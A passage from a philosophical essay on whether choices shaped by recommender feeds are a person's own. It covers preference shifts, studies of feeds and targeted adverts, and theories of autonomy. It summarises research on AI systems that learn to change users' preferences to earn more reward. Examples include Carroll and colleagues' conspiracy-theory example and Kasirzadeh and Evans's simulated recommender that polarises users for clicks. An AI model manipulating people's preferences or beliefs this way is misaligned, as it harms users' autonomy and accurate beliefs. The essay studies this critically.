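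Mbioh goes further, drawing on the theorist Karen Barad's idea of "intra-action", which holds that agency arises in the relation between people and things rather than belonging to them before they meet. On this view, the pull towards the next video in a feed comes from the user, other people's data, the training and the ranking formula working together. If that is right, "whose act is it?" is a bad question, because it assumes that the act must come from either the user or the software.

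Mbioh criticises European and British law for treating agency as something the individual possesses. Data protection law relies on users' consent, Britain's Online Safety Act gives them filters, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets them opt out of personalised recommendations. Mbioh argues that these rules treat a platform as a neutral tool, like a hammer, that people use to carry out their own intentions. This is a fair criticism of relying on opt-outs, since people rarely use the time limits that platforms already offer.

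The argument that users' agency has nearly disappeared is less convincing. Mbioh suggests that platforms may predict engagement with more than 90% accuracy, so that the gap between prediction and behaviour is negligible. But this relies on the law of large numbers, which makes averages predictable, not individuals. Suppose 5,000 people see a concert advert and each independently has a 5% chance of buying. The number of buyers will usually fall between about 220 and 280, so Sharely can forecast its sales quite well but still has very little idea whether Alice will buy. Mbioh accepts that a single user's behaviour is too noisy to predict from that user's data alone.

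Sometimes a person has to answer for an act, however many influences produced it. The ticket seller needs to know whether Alice owes the money. If she forwards a threatening post that her feed showed her, the person it threatens can reasonably hold her responsible for sending it, and may also complain about the platform. Telling the seller or the threatened person that agency arose between Alice and Sharely doesn't settle what anyone should do.

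Mbioh's most worrying example raises the same problem. Someone with depression is wondering whether to keep taking prescribed medication, and a feed leads them to videos that tell people to stop. If the person stops, their doctor has to talk to them to find out whether they understood the risks and acted for reasons they would still accept with better information. A regulator has to decide whether the platform should have foreseen the danger and changed what it recommended, and what to require of the company. Both can accept that the decision grew out of the person's contact with the feed, but that doesn't answer these questions.

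## Checking whether the system produced the endorsement

Suppose Alice uses Sharely for another year. Most evenings the feed shows her party photos and concert adverts, and hardly ever a French lesson. By the end of the year she goes out twice a week and has given up French. She is glad she made both choices and can give reasons for them. But if the feed changed what she wants, it may also have caused her to approve of these choices, so her approval is weak evidence that they are her own.

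A preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by contact with a system. Some of these shifts are welcome. Alice may have discovered a love of live music that she might never have found without the adverts. But the feed may instead have weakened an interest she valued. She would approve of her choices in either case, so we can't tell which happened by asking whether she endorses them.

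### How a feed can change people without anyone intending it

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over a series of steps. If clicks are the reward, and some posts make users more likely to click later, the program will tend to learn to show those posts. This can happen without an engineer programming it to change users, because users' tastes affect how many clicks it gets.

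The usual mathematics for such programs assumes a single, fixed reward function, which is a rule that gives each action a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change. Their model has five parts:

- a set of states s that the outside world can be in
- a set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in, which cover anything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
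- a set of actions a that the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next s and θ, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores events as the person would score them in that state

The system can influence the person because the transition rule lets its action change θ. The same action can then get two different scores, depending on which version of the person judges it.

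In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it later does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows.

| | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

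Recommenders that maximize clicks over time in effect judge each recommendation by the user's reaction at that moment. By that measure, the first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state when he sees it, and each later one scores 100. Over n steps, showing conspiracy videos every time totals 100n − 200, and doing nothing totals 10n. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but showing the videos is better over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

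A defender of this scoring might say that if conversion is really so bad for Bob, his first score should be far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that if Bob may lower his score to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his own to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. The model adds up the scores of two versions of one person, and it isn't clear what would make those scores comparable.

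The problem is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues study a class of models in which a person can move from one cognitive state to another but not back. They prove that if the system can earn more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. Planning less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. For example, clickbait gains a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

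### Which version of a person should count

One possible remedy is to go by what Bob wanted at the start. The system will then leave him alone if it learns his wants while he is in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently, and it would draw him back in if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since he will give the same answer if he is still a conspiracy theorist.

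A system that goes by people's initial wants can also push them away from those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant serves this ambition by encouraging him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it.

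A third example has the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After she exercises, she is glad it nudged her and wants more nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of Bob's feed, but any formula that considers only the scores and transitions must treat them the same.

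Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement the system should serve, and each fails somewhere.

| Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It converts Bob |
| The person at the end | It converts Bob even over a single step, because his earlier objection doesn't count |
| The person at the start | It keeps a converted Bob converted, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
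| The person as she would have become without the system | It still makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for helping someone improve on that course |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of her wants unchanged | It often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | It serves clickbait |
| One version, chosen in advance as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still turn the person into someone else, as with Derek |
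| Every possible version, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | It often allows only inaction, so Diana stays on the couch |

The failures all arise because the system can change the person whose approval is being checked. If approval counts from any version of the person the system can create, the system can produce approval for whatever it does. Excluding all those versions would also exclude approval that comes from growth or learning. Requiring every version to agree would leave very little that the system may do.

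These very simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume complete knowledge of what each version of the person wants, which no platform has. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose wants count.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

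Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning program would find and use such an opportunity. They define user tampering as influencing a user's opinions to increase later engagement. Tampering is learnable if the program can affect a user's opinions and would get more engagement by doing so. The program exploits tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learnt to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Researchers can check both claims in a simulation, but nobody can retrain a real platform's recommender on people whose opinions it never affects.

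In their simulation, a program recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only information about the user is which posts they click. Users are strongly left-wing, moderately left-wing, centrist, moderately right-wing or strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either other kind. When left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

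The program can exploit this. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing posts would produce about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring him to the 75% maximum (an assumption for illustration), showing those eight first would produce about 17 clicks in all.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the program with a standard method called Q-learning and ran it 10,000 times with each kind of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter testing centrist and left-wing posts to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts to these users, who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users' opinions didn't respond to the posts they saw, and the program just showed them what they liked. The same three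 phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in the training.

A much cruder program, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then mostly kept to the best performer, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though a nearly equal alternative existed. The result is also mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a platform might be able to give up deliberate tampering without losing many clicks.

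Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation themselves, taking the idea from studies in which contact with opposing views hardened people's opinions. The result therefore shows that a learning program can find such an effect if it exists, but it is not evidence that real users respond this way. They acknowledge that their setting is far simpler than a real platform.

Real users might also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when their opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from that starting point, their chance of clicking falls towards zero, and the feed can then influence them only through friends who keep clicking. But this defence requires people to notice the change and to think their old opinion is the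 right one to protect, and the converted Bob would do neither.

### What experiments on real feeds have found

The largest early experiments found no effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* lists further null results from Meta's platforms, where researchers reduced reshared posts, ranked like-minded sources lower or removed political adverts. These results are good evidence against large effects on political attitudes over an election campaign.

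An experiment on X that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025 did find an effect. They used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds for ten days, and measured affective polarisation (dislike of the other political side) by how warmly people felt towards the opposing party. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), ranking posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes higher increased polarisation, and ranking them lower reduced it. The effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

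Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X may explain some of the earlier null results, because it measured the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. About a quarter of the 4,965 participants who finished had been using the chronological feed. The researchers moved some of these users to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, and this group became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25% of the group that switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

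Among the much larger group who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not significantly change any of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party identification, affective polarisation or sense of well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after it was turned off. So turning off the algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Another possible explanation for the difference is that most people on the chronological feed had presumably rejected the default, and may differ from other users. Either way, the finding that users kept following these accounts is further evidence that following an account can be a less independent choice than it seems.

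*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a similar doubt about short experiments in general. If recommendations have shaped a person's network of like-minded contacts, ranking those contacts lower for a while doesn't undo that. Even a chronological feed contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared.

The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ran for longer than these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. Its five alternative rankings together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this reduction, the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change, but the gap has widened by only about 0.6 points a year in the United States in recent decades. Participants grew warmer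 towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Individually, only two rankings had a statistically significant effect: one that favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added news.

The same study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension could change feeds only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might have a larger effect.

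The experiments show that ranking can shift some political attitudes a little, in some conditions. They don't show that any platform's algorithm has learnt to change users because changed users click more, which is what user tampering means. The average effects could also hide larger ones on a few people. The researchers measured what people thought, not whether they would have accepted the change if they had known about it. That question applies to well-meant rankings too, since someone who feels warmer towards the other party after six months of re-ranked posts has undergone a preference shift, just as Bob has.

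### Judging a desire by its history

A historical condition requires that a person acquired a desire in an acceptable way and endorses it now. John Christman proposed a well-known version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is someone's own if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her ability to reflect on the process must also have been unimpaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

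To apply this, we would tell Alice how she came to prefer nights out. Software learnt that people like her click on concert adverts when they feel left out, and for a year it kept showing her photos that made her feel that way. The desire fails if she is dismayed to hear this, but passes if she is thinking clearly and is still happy to have found live music.

A user judges the history with the values she has now, so the converted Bob might hear exactly how his feed drew him in and still be grateful for it. Christman's requirement about reflection helps in some of these cases. If the videos taught Bob to treat every contrary source as part of the plot, they impaired the ability he needs to judge the videos. But a feed could change what someone values without impairing her reasoning.

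Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a purer case. Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily hard because of values she developed over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has wider interests. The dean wants more work out of Beth and hires brainwashers who secretly erase her competing values and implant copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses doing so just as fully. Any theory based only on their present states of mind implies that both women govern themselves or neither does. Mele thinks that Ann governs herself in this part of her life and Beth doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for assessing and controlling her values.

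Frankfurt disagreed. In a reply to John Martin Fischer, he wrote that if manipulators give someone a new character and he identifies with it, he is responsible for what he then does, even if the manipulators are responsible too. This view is consistent, but it means that nothing done to Beth that night affects whether her new life is hers. That is hard to accept, because the brainwashers could have given her any other values and she would have endorsed them just as fully.

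Mele's diagnosis has an advantage over Christman's test because it doesn't depend on what Beth says afterwards, but it fits feeds less well. Bob thought about the videos he watched, even if badly, and Alice compared her evenings out with her evenings in. The feed chose what they had to think about, which is far less than rewriting their values overnight. A feed comes closest to bypassing Alice's judgement when it influences her through her mood, and even then she can reconsider once the mood has passed.

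People can also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when a person's wants shrink to fit what is available, through a process she doesn't control or notice. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended.

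If Sharely stops showing Alice French lessons because party photos hold her attention for longer, and she gradually stops caring about French, her wants have narrowed to what the feed shows her, even though nobody has implanted a new one. One way to investigate is to bring the lessons back. If her interest returns within a week, she probably gave up French because she no longer saw the lessons. If it doesn't, the test hasn't settled the question, because her tastes may have matured or the change may have outlasted its cause, as with the accounts that X users kept following.

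Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people can have good reason to act on an adapted preference if they endorse it on reflection. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to her circumstances, but it would be perverse to tell her that the love isn't hers. Unlike the runner, who knows she can no longer run, Alice may not know what her feed has left out, in which case she has had no chance to consider whether she minds.

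### Friends, parents and feeds

One reply to all historical conditions is that nobody's values are self-made. Alice's parents gave her a love of languages before she could assess it, and her friends taught her what counts as a good night out. The standards she would use to judge this history also came from other people. If an outside origin disqualified a desire, nobody would have any desires of their own.

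Historical theories needn't demand that much. Mele objects to histories in which others bypass a person's capacities, and he doesn't require Ann to have built her character from nothing. The reply is still useful, because anyone who objects to feeds must then explain what makes them a worse influence than parents and friends.

One difference is that parents who teach a child to be kind would not usually teach cruelty if it held the child's attention for longer. The program in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, because both earned clicks. If a process would have promoted the opposite view just as readily, coming to hold a view through it is no evidence that the view is right. Once Bob learns this, he has a reason to re-examine his beliefs. But families can work this way too. Most parents who pass on the religion of their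 region would have passed on another one if they had lived elsewhere.

Alice can also question Brandon. If he suggests one concert after another, she can ask him why, notice that he is lonely, and allow for it. She knows much less about why her feed shows her what it does. The feed also partly controls the other influences on her, because it determines which friends' posts she sees. Parents, teachers and friends usually influence a person in different directions, which leaves her some room to choose. Alice has less of that room if her feed shows her only the friends who go out.

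Perhaps the most important difference is how an influence affects a person's ability to revise her views later. A good upbringing gives children the means to reject parts of it. Brainwashing that leaves someone unable to shed her new values takes those means away, as does a cult that forbids outside friends. By this standard, some families are worse than most feeds, and a feed that introduces Alice to people who disagree with her might be better than a narrow circle of friends.

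Of these differences, only the ability to revise bears directly on whether a desire is Alice's own. The others mainly affect how much she should trust her present approval and what to think of the company. A reasonable test would be to tell her how the desire arose, give her a few weeks with a different feed that includes what the old one left out, and see whether she still wants the same things. Many desires that people got from their families would fail this test, so failing should count as a reason for doubt, not as proof that the desire belongs to someone else.

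### Capping how far a system may shift preferences

A platform can't run this test on every user for every desire. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the total amount of influence instead. They regard it as natural and unavoidable that systems change what people want, and are concerned about changes that are large or fast. They compare a person's preferences under the actual system, π, with her preferences under a baseline, π₀, which represents how she would otherwise have developed. The gap at time t is

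Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where θₜ stands for her preferences at that time, E for the expected value, and d for some measure of distance. The system has to satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the total influence allowed from time 0 to T, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose we could measure Alice's interest in nights out on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the feed, it would have stayed at 50. With the feed, it starts at 50 and rises to 52, 55 and 59 in successive months. The gaps are 0, 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. If the budget B is 20 and the limit δ is 10, the feed is within both. But if her interest then stays at 59, the total reaches 25 in the next month and exceeds the budget, because the formula counts a lasting shift again in every period. Kanwal and Tran mean δ to limit the speed of change, but as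 written it limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden jump from 50 to 60.

Because the formula compares expected values, it can also miss influence that could go in either direction. If a feed were equally likely to make Alice much keener on going out or much less keen, the average would hardly change. And a cap treats all changes of the same size alike, whether someone has learnt to love French or come to believe in a conspiracy.

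Kanwal and Tran add other requirements that partly deal with this. One is that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would count against Bob's feed whatever he thinks of it. Another is that the person should endorse the whole course of events, looking back from the end. This brings back the original problem, because the converted Bob would endorse what happened to him.

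The hardest part is choosing the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say depends on the setting. For some systems it might be minimal intervention, while for an educational program it might be what a human tutor would have done. They concede that a baseline without intervention is the wrong standard when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A system that helped an addict stop wanting the drug would quickly use up its budget, while one that left him alone would use none of it.

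Even a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline for a social network, because the algorithm has influenced which accounts people follow. The baseline also depends on the starting date. If the comparison starts today, the baseline includes all of Sharely's past effects on Alice's tastes, and a feed that tried to revive her interest in French would count as the one influencing her. If it starts on the day she joined, someone has to estimate what she would want now if she had never used Sharely but most of her friends had.

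## When people accept the prediction as a description of themselves

Sharely can also change what Alice believes about herself. Suppose the concert advert has a caption saying Sharely chose it because of her activity on the site. She may conclude that she must be the kind of person who goes to gigs. She has then accepted the prediction, whether or not she wants to buy tickets, and the belief may affect her choices long after the concert. Whether those later choices are her own depends partly on whether the description was true before she read it.

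### Adverts as labels

Labelling people can change how they act. In a classic study described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to donate again than people who weren't. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether an advert can work as a label even if it doesn't describe the person. They reasoned that someone who knows an advert was chosen based on her online behaviour will infer what the advertiser thinks she is like. They call this inference an implied social label.

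In the first of four studies, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then saw an advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Everyone saw the same advert, but the researchers told some students that it was based on their online activity, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), students in the first group were the most likely to say the advert implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also the most likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant.

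The second study, with 197 people, used an advert for a luxury watch and asked people how sophisticated they were. The third used an environmentally friendly speaker. The fourth first asked 269 adults, with an average age of 35, how interested they were in outdoor pursuits. They then saw a hot chocolate advert with either an outdoor or an indoor theme, and rated how outdoorsy they were. The table gives average ratings from Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*

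| Advert | What people rated | Told it was based on their behaviour | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Likelihood of buying the voucher (1–7) | 4.18 | 3.56 with no explanation; 3.39 if told it was based on age and gender |
| Watch | Own sophistication (1–7) | 5.15 | 4.36 if not targeted; 4.54 if also prompted beforehand to think about sophistication |
| Green speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 if not targeted |
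| Indoor hot chocolate, seen by people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy they were (1–7) | 2.23 | 3.71 if not targeted |

People who believed the green advert was targeted at them were also more interested in donating to an environmental charity, so the label affected more than their interest in the product.

None of these adverts was really based on anyone's behaviour. People's belief that the adverts were targeted changed how they saw themselves, but only if the label was plausible. People with little interest in the outdoors felt no more outdoorsy after an outdoor advert, but they felt less outdoorsy after an indoor one, which suited them. Oetting concludes in *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* that advertising can't turn someone into an outdoorsy person. That is roughly right, but the last row of the table shows that an accurate label can strengthen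 a tendency people already have.

The experiments are good evidence that a label can change people's answers immediately afterwards, but weaker evidence that the change lasts or that it happens outside a study, where few people know why they are seeing an advert. People are supposed to be able to find out from the industry's AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle, but in one survey that Oetting cites, fewer than one in ten people knew what it meant (in another, awareness was 37%).

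The psychologist Paul Marsden prefers a simpler explanation, called priming. In *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, he suggests that the caption reminds people of their past behaviour and so brings related behaviour to mind. The watch study counts against the crudest version of this, since thinking about sophistication beforehand raised people's ratings much less than believing they had been targeted. But it doesn't rule out Marsden's version, because only the targeted group had a reason to think about their own past behaviour. If Marsden's explanation applies to Alice, she has merely been reminded of gigs she went to and hasn't accepted anyone's description of her.

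### Unflattering labels and wrong ones

Later work has mostly extended these findings rather than repeated the original experiments. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, notes that the earlier labels were all positive or neutral, whereas real adverts often sell weight-loss products or wrinkle creams. In an experiment with 120 people, Petro found some support for the idea that unflattering personalised adverts temporarily change how people see themselves. The results did not support the proposed explanation that such adverts make people feel their online behaviour has an audience. Petro also describes a 2018 study by French, in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook data influenced how the women saw themselves.

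People don't accept every label, and they may object to being targeted as members of a group. UCLA Anderson Review reports that participants rated an advertising plan less fair when it explicitly used media popular with Black audiences than when it addressed a general audience (6.06 against 7.11). *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that consumers are also less likely to buy when personalised adverts become too intrusive.

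People sometimes find reasons to accept a label that is wrong. Petro describes two studies in which people looked at the interests that advertising systems had assigned to them. In one, by Eslami and colleagues, many participants tried to justify incorrect interests instead of concluding that the algorithm was wrong. In the other, by Hautea and colleagues, people often assumed that a surprising interest reflected something they had done online, even though they couldn't remember doing it. So even if people accept only labels they find plausible, this may protect them less than it seems to, because they can come up with explanations that make a wrong label plausible.

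Students in the restaurant study responded to a label they thought was based on their own behaviour, but not to one based on age and gender. Since recommenders also rely on similar users' behaviour, a caption such as "based on your activity" makes a prediction sound more personal than it is. Alice might take the prediction less seriously if the caption said that people with histories like hers often click on this advert.

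### Conforming to a prediction or resisting it

An advert only implies what someone is like, but a system can also tell a person what she will do, and she may not want to be so predictable. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to reassert a threatened freedom. In a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, participants took a personality test and then chose between card designs. They went against the researchers' predictions more often when the researchers claimed medium or high accuracy than when they claimed low accuracy.

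Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested the same idea with real money. They assume that people like to believe they have free will, and that acting against a prediction supports this belief. In their model, a person who gives away a share x of her money, after hearing a forecast f, has a utility of

U = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is her satisfaction from giving, αx is what it costs her, and v(p) is the value she gets from believing, with probability p, that she is free. This probability rises as her gift x moves further from the forecast f. So even if the forecast is what she would have given anyway, hearing it gives her a reason to give a different amount.

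The experiment used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Each of the 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, income and religion to predict whether each person would give at most 25%, between 25% and 50%, or more than half. It was right about 62% of the time in tests. One group saw their predictions and another did not. In a third group, a "human expert" who had tried the program decided whether participants would see their predictions.

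Seeing a prediction had no significant effect on how far people strayed outside the predicted range. But people who saw one gave less, averaging 31.5% when they received it directly from the program, compared with 35.8% in the group with no predictions. In a further analysis of people who scored high on reactance, those who saw a prediction fell about 3.8 percentage points further below the predicted range.

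It's hard to say whether people were conforming to the prediction or resisting it. Someone who had planned to give 100 points and is told that she will give "between 51 and 100" can keep 40 more for herself and still match the prediction, but resistance could equally explain a smaller gift. The content of the prediction may not have been the cause, because people whose expert had withheld it gave about 6.7 percentage points less than the group with no predictions. Being told that someone had found the program unhelpful seems to have affected them at least as much as a prediction would have.

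The contrast with the adverts makes some sense. A label such as "sophisticated" is flattering and supposedly based on what a person has done. The predictions in the dictator game told people they would give a stranger less than half, which isn't flattering, and were based on demographic facts. Predictions based on such facts had no effect in the restaurant study either.

People can also respond to the mere existence of a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about choosing after someone has predicted the choice. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking only box B. But a person who thinks the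 AI can foresee her choice may take only box B, reasoning that people who do so tend to find it full.

In the first study, 41% of participants took only box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and about 15%. No AI had actually made a prediction. People who took one box and people who took both had similar beliefs about how accurate the AI was, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choices. In hypothetical everyday situations, such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than those by an AI.

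In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, and more of them did so as the rounds went on. Across both halves, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people learned to take the dollar as well because box B had been empty every time, but that doesn't explain why the other half, for whom box B was always full, didn't also learn to take both. Either way, there is little sign that people came to see themselves as the AI described them. The experiment shows that predictions can influence what people do without changing how they see themselves.

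### House, Hao and Farah

Brown argues that accepting a prediction can help people understand themselves. He thinks people learn who they are from others as well as from introspection. A mother who asks her brash son how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month may help him judge whether he should become an oncologist. Recommendations can have a similar effect, partly because online behaviour can reveal things that people don't tell their friends.

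One real example is the BBC journalist Ellie House. Netflix recommended her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". House came to realise that she was bisexual.

Brown also invents two cases. In one, Hao is a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife, Jing, since his early twenties, and his attraction to men has never played much of a part in his life. He notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people, and concludes that he behaves like one of them online. He starts to want to present himself that way and to explore his bisexuality.

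Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she thinks, "I thought I was a progressive Muslim, but I behave like a conservative one." She spends more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives.

Both may be wrong about why they see these posts. Hao might live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and Farah in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslims. If the system relied mainly on location, the posts are hardly evidence about either of them. This mistake would do less harm to Hao, because he already knew he was bisexual and used the feed only to think about what that meant to him. Farah would be seeing less of her family because of the mistake, and as Brown puts it, there is no point in trying to overcome a part of yourself that isn't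 there.

Farah's decision to see less of her relatives fails Graff's condition that the reason a person acts on should be a real one, because she acts on a falsehood. The decision could still look like her own by the earlier checks, since she endorses it and it fits her commitment to being a progressive. She might have other good reasons for it, but she would then have to ask whether they are enough to justify it without the feed.

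### Doyle's objection

The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with relying on algorithms to learn about one's own mind, even when they are accurate. Brown discusses Doyle's example of Amazon's Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to give her wristband's reading as her reason for saying that she is angry.

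According to Brown, Doyle argues that algorithms of this kind reason about a person from data about other people in the same reference class. But what a person believes, wants and intends is up to her, so inferring it from other people's behaviour fails to respect her as the one who decides. Doyle compares this to the worry that using such predictions in criminal courts can amount to "guilt by membership in a reference class". Someone who lets an algorithm settle what she believes, wants or intends is no longer deciding it for herself.

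Brown replies that House and Hao did not defer to the recommender, because they treated their feeds as a reason to ask questions, such as "Could I be bisexual?", which it couldn't answer for them. Doyle himself limits his objection to pure deference, where someone takes a result at face value instead of weighing it with the rest of her evidence. Brown also argues that people can sensibly use evidence about others to make decisions about their own lives. For instance, someone deciding whether to have a child might ask how parenthood has turned out for people like her, though philosophers dispute this use of evidence.

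Another reason this reply works for House is that people don't usually decide whom they are attracted to, so evidence can help them find out, much as a friend's remark might. It is different if Alice wonders whether she still intends to learn French. A prediction that she will skip tonight's lesson may be accurate, but she can't learn from it whether the plan is worth keeping. If she concludes from it that she has given up French, she is treating a decision she still has to make as a fact she can discover. She could instead take it as a warning and put her phone in another room. Such a warning might have helped the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, who underestimated how much they would use their phones.

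The advert experiments, however, seem to weaken Brown's distinction. Participants rejected labels that didn't fit, so they weren't simply deferring. They considered the advert alongside what they knew about themselves, as Brown recommends, and still changed their view of themselves because of evidence the researchers had made up. Treating a prediction as evidence is reasonable only if one has some idea of how reliable it is.

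Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, gives a different reason for doubting that algorithms could know people better than people know themselves. On this account, self-understanding is a person's ongoing attempt to make sense of experiences that matter to her. An algorithm produces a classification designed for prediction, which often has no meaning to anyone until a person puts it into words. Razinsky accepts that self-knowledge is partial and biased, and that algorithms can outperform it, but argues that a complete and unbiased record of someone would leave out her own imperfect efforts to understand herself, which are part of who she is. Even if Razinsky is right, a classification can still prompt those efforts, as House's recommendations did.

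### Expressing, discovering or creating a self

Someone who accepts a prediction as a description of herself may be *expressing* a view she already had or *discovering* something true of her that she hadn't recognised. Or the prediction may be *creating* the trait, because she starts to live up to it. She may say "Yes, that's me" in all three cases, so her own report won't always settle which it is, but other observations can help.

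| Observation | Expressing | Discovering | Creating |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she described herself beforehand | In the same way | Differently, or not at all | Differently, or not at all |
| Signs of the trait before the prediction, outside the feed | Yes | Yes, though she hadn't connected them | Few or none |
| Whether a false but believable label would have had the same effect | No, she would have noticed the error | Probably not for long | Yes |
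| What happens if she learns that the prediction was baseless | Nothing changes | She still finds the earlier signs convincing | She doubts the description, unless she has since found other reasons for it |

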